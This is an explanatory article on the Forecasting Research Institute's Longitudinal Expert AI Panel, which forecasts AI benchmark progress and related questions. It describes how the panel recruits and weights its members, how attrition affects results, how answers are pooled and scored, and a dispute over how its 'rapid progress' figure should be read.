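# Standing expert panels that forecast AI benchmark progress, 2025 to 2026

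## What a standing forecasting panel is, and why AI progress has one

A standing forecasting panel is a fixed group of people who answer forecasting questions about one subject over several years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is one for artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that studies how well people predict, launched it in June 2025. Its members are AI researchers, AI company staff, economists and AI policy specialists, along with some forecasters with proven skill and a larger sample of the American public. They answer five or six questions in each round, called a wave, and FRI intends to run one roughly every month for at least three years.

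People who make decisions about AI rely on expert opinions, and those opinions differ widely. Heads of AI companies talk of systems that cure all diseases and replace whole classes of jobs, while sceptics expect at most a modest gain in productivity. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that such claims rarely include forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. They built the panel, known as LEAP, to collect forecasts that precise.

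### Benchmarks, forecasts and superforecasters

AI progress is easiest to forecast where researchers measure it, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI models. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, built FrontierMath from hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take an expert mathematician hours or days. Epoch AI keeps the problems unpublished and designed them so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A model's score is the percentage of problems it solves.

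A benchmark's best score on a given date is the highest result published for any model by then. On 16 April 2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%, achieved by OpenAI's o4-mini. A best score can fall only if someone corrects the benchmark or withdraws a result.

A forecast can be scored only if the question specifies a quantity, a date and a rule for settling the answer. Two forecasters could understand "Models will soon be good at mathematics" differently and both claim to have been right. In LEAP's first wave, FRI asked for the highest accuracy that any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Before answering, members saw the resolution criteria, under which Epoch AI's reported scores would settle the question. If Epoch AI changed the problems, other than by adding a harder fourth tier that the question excluded, FRI would pay to test leading models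 on the April 2025 version. FRI could also adjust or disqualify the score of a model that did much better because it had seen the problems in training.

A superforecaster is a person with a record of very accurate forecasts. Most of LEAP's superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record comes mostly from geopolitics, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to AI. FRI included them alongside the experts partly to find out whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill helps more.

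### A single survey, a repeated survey and a panel

Suppose a researcher wants to know what people expect the best score on a mathematics benchmark to be at the end of next year. In spring she asks Ana, Ben and Chloe, who answer 20%, 40% and 60%, an average of 40%. This single survey shows what three people thought in spring.

In autumn, after a new model has come out, she puts the same question to Dev, Eva and Farid. This is a repeated survey with new people. They answer 50%, 60% and 70%, so the average is 60%, 20 points higher than in spring. The new model may have impressed everybody, or Dev, Eva and Farid may have been optimists all along who would have given the same answers in spring.

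Suppose she goes back to Ana, Ben and Chloe instead, and they answer 30%, 45% and 45%. Their average is still 40%, although two of them raised their forecasts and one cut hers. The 20-point rise therefore came at least partly from the choice of respondents. Only this design, called a panel, lets the researcher see individuals change their minds.

The same point in symbols, with A for the first group and B for the second:

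mean_B(autumn) − mean_A(spring) = [mean_B(autumn) − mean_B(spring)] + [mean_B(spring) − mean_A(spring)]

The first bracket measures how much people changed their minds, and the second measures the effect of surveying different people. When a repeated survey recruits new people each time, nobody has recorded mean_B(spring), so the researcher knows the sum of the two brackets but not either one. In a panel, A and B are the same people, so the second bracket is zero.

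Pollsters track public opinion with fresh samples because the second bracket is close to zero when both samples are large, random and from the same population. This is harder with AI researchers, because the field's membership changes quickly and most researchers invited to a survey don't respond. Even a perfect pair of samples would hide changes that cancel out, like Chloe's.

One weakness of panels is attrition, the loss of members between waves. If Chloe drops out and the other two repeat their spring answers, the average falls from 40% to 30% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only matched panelists, the people who answered the same question in both waves, avoids this problem. The question's wording also has to stay the same.

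### Surveys of AI researchers before LEAP

Before 2025, most of what people knew about expert expectations for AI came from surveys of researchers who published at machine learning conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best known of these in 2016, with 352 responses from NeurIPS and ICML authors, and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They mainly asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

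Grace and colleagues also considered the objection that experts may be poor forecasters, since a long study of political forecasting had found them less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. They replied that progress in many technical fields has been remarkably regular over long periods, and that experts could use this regularity to make predictions. They also asked about nearer milestones, many of which respondents expected within a decade, so that others could later check the forecasts.

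Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2019 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They surveyed a new group of conference authors and used 296 of the 524 responses. They also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers the researchers could match to their earlier ones. As far as they knew, nobody had gone back to the same respondents for an AI forecast before.

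The new respondents put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2058 given by the 2016 sample. The 49 returning respondents moved from 2062 to 2076. Anyone who saw only the new respondents' answers would have concluded that researchers' views had hardly changed in three years, though those who answered both times had become much more cautious.

That contrast illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about AI researchers. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 49 people. The two groups also answered different questions. Returning respondents got the 2016 definition again, while new respondents got an easier one, under which machines need only beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents should expect machines to meet an easier target sooner, so the apparent stability among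 new respondents may conceal some drift towards later dates.

Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America, in an analysis that included only personal characteristics. When the analysis also included features of the survey, only the framing of the question was a significant predictor. People asked for the year for a given probability gave much earlier dates than people asked for the probability for a given year.

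AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 with nearly identical questions. It contacted about 4,271 authors and received 738 responses. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. (Zhang and colleagues' figure of 2058 comes from the same 2016 answers, combined by another method.) The researchers also sent everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey their old questions, to form a second matched sample, but the published summary doesn't report that group's results separately. Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) describes the survey as old questions put to "a mostly-new set of humans". It also reports that the framing effect persisted, with an aggregate forecast of 29 years away among people who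 named years and 46 among people who named probabilities.

Grace and colleagues surveyed authors again in 2023, and the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved much earlier, to 2047 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this as a shift of 13 years in a single year, though AI Impacts' figure of 2059 for the previous survey would make it 12. Most of the shift was probably a real change of mind, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier. But the 2023 survey also drew authors from six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants, and the two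 medians aren't enough to work out how much of the shift came from that.

### How LEAP began, and what it was meant to fix

Sarma and colleagues suggest that LEAP may separate real changes in experts' views from noise by questioning a consistent group repeatedly. Before the panel existed, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for FRI to create a panel of AI experts, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues also credit support from Craig Falls. After the launch, FRI ran three waves, on AI progress in general, AI in science and the adoption of AI. It published the first report on 10 November 2025, by which time 339 experts had completed at least one wave. The report describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts, and cites the matched samples of 2019 and 2022 as the only earlier case of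 repeated questioning its authors could find.

Murphy and colleagues list five weaknesses of earlier surveys and pair each with a feature of LEAP that is meant to help with it.

1. Earlier surveys drew on too narrow a group, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not. Most invited only conference authors. FRI recruits computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, and weights their answers to resemble the larger group it first set out to invite.

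2. Views change, and a one-time survey misses it. A panel can follow the same people.

3. Vague questions make it hard to say who was right. FRI writes resolution criteria in advance and shows them to the forecasters. It does not always succeed: it dropped a question about AI in school lessons from the first report because so many people had misread it.

4. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in time to use it. Earlier surveys often asked about 10, 20 or 50 years ahead. FRI mixes distant dates with near ones, the first at the end of 2025, in the hope that short-run accuracy will show whose long-run views deserve more trust. The existing evidence is discouraging, since FRI's analysis of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs.

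5. Forecasting is hard work, and a respondent on a flat fee has little reason to do it well or to answer honestly. FRI pays for participation and adds prizes for accuracy. It also supplies background data with each question, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The data have a cost, which Murphy and colleagues admit: people who all read the same briefing make less independent forecasts, and a crowd's accuracy depends partly on independence.

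The second item sets LEAP apart from its predecessors, but FRI has made only limited progress on it so far. Each wave has its own questions. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, covers a fourth wave on AI-driven research and the companies behind it. So the same people have answered many times, but mostly on different questions. FRI planned from the start to wait until the second year before returning to old questions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that it gathered updates on a first-wave question "for the first time" in Wave 8, and that question concerned AI's effect on society, not a benchmark score. If members forecast one benchmark in the summer and another in the winter, the gap between the two forecasts reflects both any change of mind and the difference between the benchmarks.

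There are two things to find out from the panel: how its members' forecasts changed as companies released new models, and whether forecasting repeatedly made them underestimate progress less. The second question only makes sense if the forecasts were too low to begin with. There is some reason to think they were, because Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that both experts and superforecasters substantially underestimated AI progress in FRI's earlier work. A few misses would not be enough to show this for LEAP itself. Its forecasts would have to fall below the outcomes on average, over many questions.

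## Who is on the panel, who leaves, and how answers are weighted

A panel's median forecast depends partly on who is on it. FRI wanted the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult about AI. Nobody keeps a register of them, so FRI assembled its own list from citation databases, conference papers, company records and staff pages.

### How FRI chose the experts

To find computer scientists, FRI started with OpenAlex, a database of academic citations. It took papers on AI topics published since 2012, dropped those with fewer than 30 citations, and picked the 200 authors with the most citations. Citation counts favour people with long careers, so FRI added 100 authors who published their first work within the past 12 years. It also invited lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences, since 2021. To rank a paper,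 FRI multiplied each reviewer's rating by their stated confidence, then divided the sum by N^0.9, where N is the number of reviews. Compared with a plain average, which divides by N, this slightly favours papers with more reviews.

To recruit economists, FRI searched RePEc, a database of economics papers, for up to 300 of the most cited authors on the economics of AI. A second search, on growth and technology, added 57 more (FRI had meant to invite 50, but Murphy and colleagues report a clerical error). FRI also invited 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from all fields.

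Industry staff came from two sources. FRI identified 209 contributors to recent models from the 20 labs that ranked highest by training compute or on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. It then picked technical staff at random from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks and Waymo. It aimed for 550 people from these companies but could identify only 370.

To find policy specialists, FRI listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and chose five research staff at random from each. It also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and 12 of them joined.

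Too few people accepted, so FRI went back for more names. In the table, "joined" means that someone completed at least one survey.

| Group | First list | Expanded list | Joined | Joined, as share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Overall, about 7% of the people on the expanded lists joined. Industry was the hardest group to recruit. FRI nearly tripled its list of industry candidates but still got fewer members from industry than from any other group.

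FRI also asked the people it invited to recommend others, which led to another 172 invitations. It asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which was sensible because people tend to know others who think like them. A referred person had to meet the criteria for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for PhD students and postgraduate researchers). This rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

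The table adds up to 280 people, grouped by the list where FRI found them. The published total for the first three waves is 339, and the other 59 are probably mostly referrals. FRI classified the 339 by current job, so a well-cited academic who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. By this classification, there were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Of the industry staff, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. More than half of the computer scientists and nearly four-fifths of the economists were professors.

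### Superforecasters, the public, and pay

Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc., the company that maintains the list of them, and 60 superforecasters took part in the first three waves.

The public sample had 1,400 members. Most had already taken part in demanding FRI projects through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for recruiting survey participants. FRI invited about 2,600 of these people, then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people without a degree because it had too few of both. It weights the public sample to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Even so, the members differ from most Americans in having volunteered for weeks of forecasting.

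Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters receive half that and members of the public receive $8 per survey, with prizes for accuracy on top. Despite the lower fee, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert, while the median member of the public spent 29 minutes. The flat fee works out to about $227 an hour for an expert and $56 for a superforecaster. The true rates are lower because the survey's timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up.

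FRI removed people who made very little effort, which it defined as averaging under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per written explanation. This excluded two experts and 35 members of the public. FRI required both conditions because several members finish quickly by skipping questions they have inside information about.

### How raking works

The experts who accepted FRI's invitation differed from the full group of invitees most clearly in their ties to Effective Altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is strongly interested in risks from AI. Murphy and colleagues found such ties among 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees. They defined ties broadly and counted, for example, anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, whether or not they identify with the movement.

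To correct such differences FRI uses raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives each respondent a weight, so that the weighted panel resembles the invited group on certain known traits. For a single trait the calculation is simple:

weight = share among invitees ÷ share among respondents

- People with EA ties: 0.14 ÷ 0.28 = 0.5
- Everyone else: 0.86 ÷ 0.72 = 1.19

The weighting counts each person with EA ties as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2 people. Suppose people with EA ties expect a benchmark score of 80% on average and the rest expect 50%. The unweighted average is 0.28 × 80 + 0.72 × 50 = 58.4%. The weighted average is 0.14 × 80 + 0.86 × 50 = 54.2%, which would be the average for everyone invited if the invitees in each category had the same views as those who responded.

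FRI rakes on eight traits: EA ties, age, experience, gender, continent, education, group of expertise and employment at a top AI lab. It can't correct them one after another and stop, because each correction disturbs the others. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top lab, compared with 18% of invitees. (FRI counts as top labs the ten that produced the 20 models trained with the most computing power.)

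For example, a panel of 100 respondents might include 28 people with EA ties and 8 employees of top labs, with 4 people in both groups. Correcting the EA share to its target of 14% makes those 4 count as 2 people and the other 4 lab employees count as 4.8. This lowers the lab share from 8% to 6.8%, further below its target of 18%. Multiplying lab employees' weights by 18 ÷ 6.8, and everyone else's by 82 ÷ 93.2, corrects the lab share but raises the EA share to 15.9%. A second EA correction restores the 14% and leaves the lab share at 17.7%. The corrections get smaller with each round, and the procedure ends once they are negligible.

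For LEAP's first wave, Murphy and colleagues report this result:

| Trait | Target | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The fit is good but not exact, and the share with postgraduate degrees moved slightly away from its target.

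FRI chose one of the targets itself, giving each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, although policy specialists were 35% of the 339 experts and economists 20%. Based on this target alone, each policy specialist's answer has a weight of about 0.7 and each economist's has a weight of 1.25. Industry staff made up 36% of the people FRI invited, so weights based on the invitations would have given them considerably more influence.

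### What reweighting did to the forecasts

Weighting the answers changed the experts' median forecasts very little. FRI measured the change for each forecast by subtracting the unweighted median from the weighted one and dividing by the standard deviation of the individual answers. The typical change was zero in all three waves, and the largest was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations, in Wave 2. If the answers to a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be a fall of just under 8 points.

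There are two likely reasons. A median moves only when weight shifts from one side of the middle to the other, so moderate weights have fairly little effect on it. The four groups of experts also gave similar forecasts, so changing how much each group counts can't matter much. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

So the recorded traits have little bearing on people's forecasts, but traits FRI never recorded might matter more. For instance, people who find AI exciting may be more willing to spend 44 minutes a month on the panel and may also expect faster progress. The 7% who joined could differ in this way from the 93% who did not, and weighting by age or continent would not remove the difference. Murphy and colleagues accept that the traits they weight by might not capture all the variation in opinion. Weighting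 also cannot add experts who were missing from the lists.

The shortage of top-lab staff calls for particular caution because these people may have seen models that nobody outside their company has. Even 8% of all 339 experts would be fewer than 30 people. On this trait alone, each gets a weight of 0.18 ÷ 0.08 = 2.25, so one person's unusual opinion counts more than double. The weighting also relies on lab employees who took part thinking like colleagues who declined.

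### Who stops answering

The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between Wave 1 and Wave 2, and by another 4% between Wave 2 and Wave 3. The second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy specialists. Many people evidently quit after trying the survey once, but most of those who returned for Wave 2 also completed Wave 3.

Counts for later waves are harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 4, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, doesn't give the number of respondents. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a wave in February 2026 had 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public.

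That is 68% of the experts, 92% of the superforecasters and 50% of the public who had completed at least one of the first three waves. These percentages somewhat overstate how many people left, since a person who skipped February may have returned in March. The mix of experts hardly changed. Economists went from 20% to 23% of the total, and computer scientists stayed at 22%.

Why people leave a panel matters as much as how many leave. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of panel attrition, separates members whom researchers can't locate from those who don't respond. It lists fatigue, fading interest and busyness as possible reasons for not responding. Researchers can usually find a professor or a think-tank fellow, so most of the people LEAP has lost probably just stopped responding. If the busiest people at AI companies drop out first, or the people who find AI least interesting,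 the remaining panel will be skewed.

A small invented panel shows what this can do to a median. Nine people forecast a benchmark score:

- Economists: 30%, 35%, 40%
- Policy specialists: 45%, 50%, 60%
- Industry staff: 70%, 75%, 80%

If a nine-person panel has a median forecast of 50% and the two economists who answered 30% and 35% leave, the median of the remaining seven is 60%. Raking can correct this by giving the one remaining economist, who answered 40%, three times the weight of anyone else, which returns the median to 50%.

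Suppose instead that the two lowest forecasters in every group leave. The remaining answers are 40%, 60% and 80%, and the median is again 60%. Losing these sceptics doesn't change the panel's recorded traits. Each group still makes up a third of the panel, so raking on group gives everybody the same weight and the median stays at 60%.

In its American Trends Panel, a long-running survey of the US public, the Pew Research Center gives each member a starting weight based on their probability of being selected. It then corrects for people who ignored the recruitment survey and for those who left over time. FRI can't calculate comparable starting weights because it had no complete list of AI experts to sample from. Murphy and colleagues plan to monitor whether attrition is biasing the results. FRI has the earlier forecasts of everyone who left, so it could check whether they had expected less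 progress than those who stayed. When a question is repeated, it can also limit the comparison to panelists who answered each time.

### The same questions put to a different sample

Karger and colleagues' survey about AI and the economy provides a rare chance to see how much the choice of respondents matters, because LEAP's members answered a shortened version of it. Karger and colleagues recruited their own sample of economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and members of the public, and surveyed them between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. LEAP's members responded between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The two projects shared several researchers and recruited from similar lists.

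Both surveys described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked for the probability of each. The table gives the median probabilities for the slow and rapid scenarios.

| Group (respondents in Karger and colleagues' sample; in LEAP) | Slow: Karger and colleagues | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: Karger and colleagues | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69; 54) | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
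| Industry and policy (52; 126) | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters (38; 55) | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public (401; 706) | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

LEAP's experts thought rapid AI progress considerably more likely than Karger and colleagues' sample did, but the two groups were much closer on how it would affect US economic growth. If AI advances rapidly, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' sample expected annual growth of 3.3% in 2030, and the median economist in LEAP expected 3.0%. Without assuming any scenario, both expected 2.5%.

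Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in who was surveyed, or when, could explain the gap. Economists made up 57% of their experts and only 23% of LEAP's, but this difference can't fully explain the gap, which is just as visible among economists alone. The two groups of economists may also differ. LEAP found most of its economists through their work on AI, and people who study AI may expect more from it. Karger and colleagues also set out to recruit sizeable groups of growth economists and of famous economists from any field.

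Timing may also explain the difference, since some people in the separate sample answered four months before LEAP's members did and had seen fewer new models. The public's answers barely differed between the surveys, which fits this explanation if experts follow new releases more closely than the public does. Another possible explanation is that LEAP's members had spent months forecasting AI progress by then, and that those still answering in February were the most interested. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

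The gap is large compared with the spread of answers within LEAP. A quarter of LEAP's economists put the chance of rapid progress at 10% or less, so the median economist in the other sample would have been among LEAP's more sceptical members.

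## How a question is asked, combined and scored

Before FRI publishes a forecast, it chooses the question's wording, shows panel members some background, collects several numbers from each member and reduces all of these to a single number. Each step can change the result. The example here is a Wave 3 question about AI at work, because Murphy and colleagues use it to explain their method. FRI handles benchmark questions, such as the one on FrontierMath, in much the same way.

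### From a draft to a set of answers

FRI takes ideas for questions from research papers, policy reports, prediction sites, the public writings of prominent people in AI, its academic advisers and its own members. In Wave 1, for example, it asked members to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. It condensed the replies into seven limitations, including invented facts and a lack of long-term memory, and in Wave 2 asked what share of LEAP's experts would consider each one serious by the end of 2030. FRI plans to repeat some questions every year. It asks others only once, which lets it react quickly to a new model or benchmark.

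In the Wave 3 question, FRI asked for the percentage of US work hours in which people would use generative AI in 2025, 2027 and 2030. The answer will come from a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study based on workers' own reports. If there is no new edition, FRI's appointed experts will choose a similar study.

Members saw a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure members saw and more than four times the revised one. Members might well have answered higher if they had seen 4.1%, but there is no way to know.

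Members give a probability for yes-or-no questions, a single estimate for some quantities, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for most other quantities, including benchmark scores and work hours. A member who answers 9%, 18% and 28% sees a 25% chance of a result below 9%, a 50% chance below 18% and a 75% chance below 28%.

The three numbers divide the possible results into four ranges that the member considers equally likely. Even a member who judges their uncertainty perfectly should see one result in four land above their 75th percentile. One benchmark score above that percentile is weak evidence of a bad forecast, but the same miss on many questions would be strong evidence.

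Members type their numbers into boxes or drag points on a chart, and can revise them for a short time. FRI then moves each impossible value to the nearest possible one and drops answers whose percentiles are out of order. It also raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19%, the best score at the time, to 19%. These checks affect less than 1% of forecasts.

Members also explain each forecast in writing, and the experts' explanations averaged 92 words. Human judges and language models grade the explanations, and FRI gives prizes for the best. FRI keeps the grading criteria secret so that members can't tailor their explanations to them.

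The explanations sometimes show that people with different forecasts interpreted the question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives an example involving the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more. Members with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of human work as substantial help, while those with low forecasts tended to read the phrase more strictly. One member with a low forecast pointed out that the criteria require a contribution that people probably could not have produced without AI.

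In the same wave, FRI asked what percentage of scientific papers would mention AI methods in their abstracts in 2030. Some members gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it. Their low forecasts were therefore not a sign of pessimism about AI.

### Combining the answers

FRI's headline figure is usually the weighted median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts, with weights that correct for who joined the panel. A few extreme answers can't move this figure far, and Murphy and colleagues cite research in which a simple median performs well on many kinds of question. However, the figure doesn't show how unsure each expert was.

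To include that uncertainty, FRI also builds a pooled distribution. It fits a smooth probability curve to each expert's three percentiles, using a beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. It then takes a weighted average of the curves. Drawing a value from the pooled distribution is the same as picking an expert at random and drawing a value from that expert's curve.

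Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score:

| Forecaster | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Ben | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| Chloe | 78% | 80% | 82% |

The median of the medians is 40%. The medians of the outer columns are 38% and 42%, which makes the panel look very confident. Each person's curve makes up a third of the pooled distribution. If the curves barely overlap, the pool's 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way through Ana's third, at 22%, and its 75th percentile lies a quarter of the way through Chloe's third, at 78%. The pooled range is so much wider because it includes the disagreement among three confident forecasters, at least two of whom will turn out to be badly wrong.

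The real answers on work hours in 2030 were less extreme:

| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' 50th percentiles | 9% to 30% |
| Median 25th percentile to median 75th percentile | 9% to 28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The law of total variance separates people's own uncertainty from their disagreement with each other. If X is the result and F is a forecaster picked at random, then:

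Var(X) = E[Var(X | F)] + Var(E[X | F])

E[Var(X | F)] is the average of the forecasters' own variances, so it measures how uncertain individual forecasters are. Var(E[X | F]) is the variance of their mean forecasts, so it measures how much they disagree. In the example, the means of 20, 40 and 80 have a variance of 622. If each forecaster's curve has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average variance within forecasters is 9. Disagreement then makes up almost 99% of the total variance of 631.

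Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the percentile questions in LEAP's first three waves, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them. Consulting a single expert therefore misses about half of the variation in the panel's views, even if that expert is open about their own uncertainty.

On work hours, the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share of variance due to each expert's own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. For 2030, this implies a standard deviation of about 16 points within a typical expert's forecast and about 15 points between the experts' means. Both are larger than for 2025, but the disagreement between experts grew more.

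These splits depend on the fitted curves. Members don't describe their forecasts below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where half of the probability lies, and variance is very sensitive to extreme values. Murphy and colleagues warn that the curves may be less reliable in these tails. They add that the pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, since pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. The pool works better as a description of the range of opinion than as the panel's best guess.

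When members divide 100% among several scenarios, FRI reports the average forecast for each scenario instead of its usual median, because the averages still add up to 100% and the medians might not.

### Settling the answer

FRI prefers to settle questions with outside data. If the data it named in advance aren't available, it usually turns to at least three specialists from outside the panel. For questions that no data can settle, it may ask LEAP's members on the closing date for their best estimate of the true value, and use that.

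FRI is also considering intersubjective metrics, which reward members according to how their answers compare with other members' answers, without needing any outside measurement. Murphy and colleagues report that FRI did not use such a metric to settle any question in the first three waves.

Even clear criteria can exclude an event that many people would have counted. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panel members when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. FRI ruled that the order did not meet the criteria because Anthropic had already released both models. Members who had expected governments to start restricting powerful models that summer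 will therefore get no credit for this order, even though they were right in substance.

### Scoring and prizes

Once FRI knows the answer to a question, it calculates how far each forecast was from the answer, using a different rule for each form of answer. All the rules are proper, which means members can expect the best score if they report what they believe.

For probabilities, FRI uses the Brier score:

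loss = (p − o)²

A member who forecasts a probability p loses (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A member who gives an event a 10% chance loses 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. If a member believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They control only the first term, so they minimize their expected loss by reporting q, which makes that term zero.

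For percentiles, FRI uses the S-score, also known as pinball loss. If f is the forecast for percentile α (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and x is the outcome:

- loss = α(x − f) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- loss = (1 − α)(f − x) if the outcome is below the forecast

Suppose a member forecasts 60, 75 and 85 for a benchmark score and the outcome is 90.

| Percentile | Forecast | Distance from outcome | Weight | Points lost |
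|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 60 | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 50th | 75 | 15 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 75th | 85 | 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

The total is 18.75 points. The 75th percentile has the largest weight here because the member gave scores above 85 only a one-in-four chance. If the outcome had been below 85, its weight would have been 0.25.

A member who answered 74, 75 and 76 would have lost 22 points. If the outcome had been 75, this narrow forecast would have lost only 0.5 points, compared with 6.25 for the wider one. A narrow range scores better when the member's confidence is justified, so members have no reason to make their ranges wider or narrower than their real uncertainty.

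FRI scores single estimates by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. The best answer under this rule is the average of the outcomes a member considers possible, weighted by how probable the member thinks each one is. This average can differ a lot from the outcome the member considers most likely.

FRI then rescales the scores so that a question measured in billions of dollars doesn't outweigh one measured in percentages, and forecasters aren't penalised for trying hard questions. Murphy and colleagues left the full formula to a later update, but they promise that answering a question will never reduce anyone's chance of a prize.

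They also acknowledge that honest answers are the best strategy only if payment rises in proportion to accuracy. If a few large prizes go to the top scorers, a member may do better by gambling on an extreme forecast, because a forecast close to everyone else's rarely comes first.

### The "rapid progress" dispute

In Wave 1, FRI described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take such a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or less.

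FRI asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. The question is panel-resolved, meaning that its answer depends on what members later say. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI presented in its first report as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Another member, who writes as titotal, developed the argument in December 2025.

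Consider an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens. She also expects 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because people will judge the same evidence differently. Her expected share is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

titotal also gets 35% with similar numbers. This is the best answer under squared error, the question's scoring rule. If FRI had used absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 20%, the share she considers most likely, but neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

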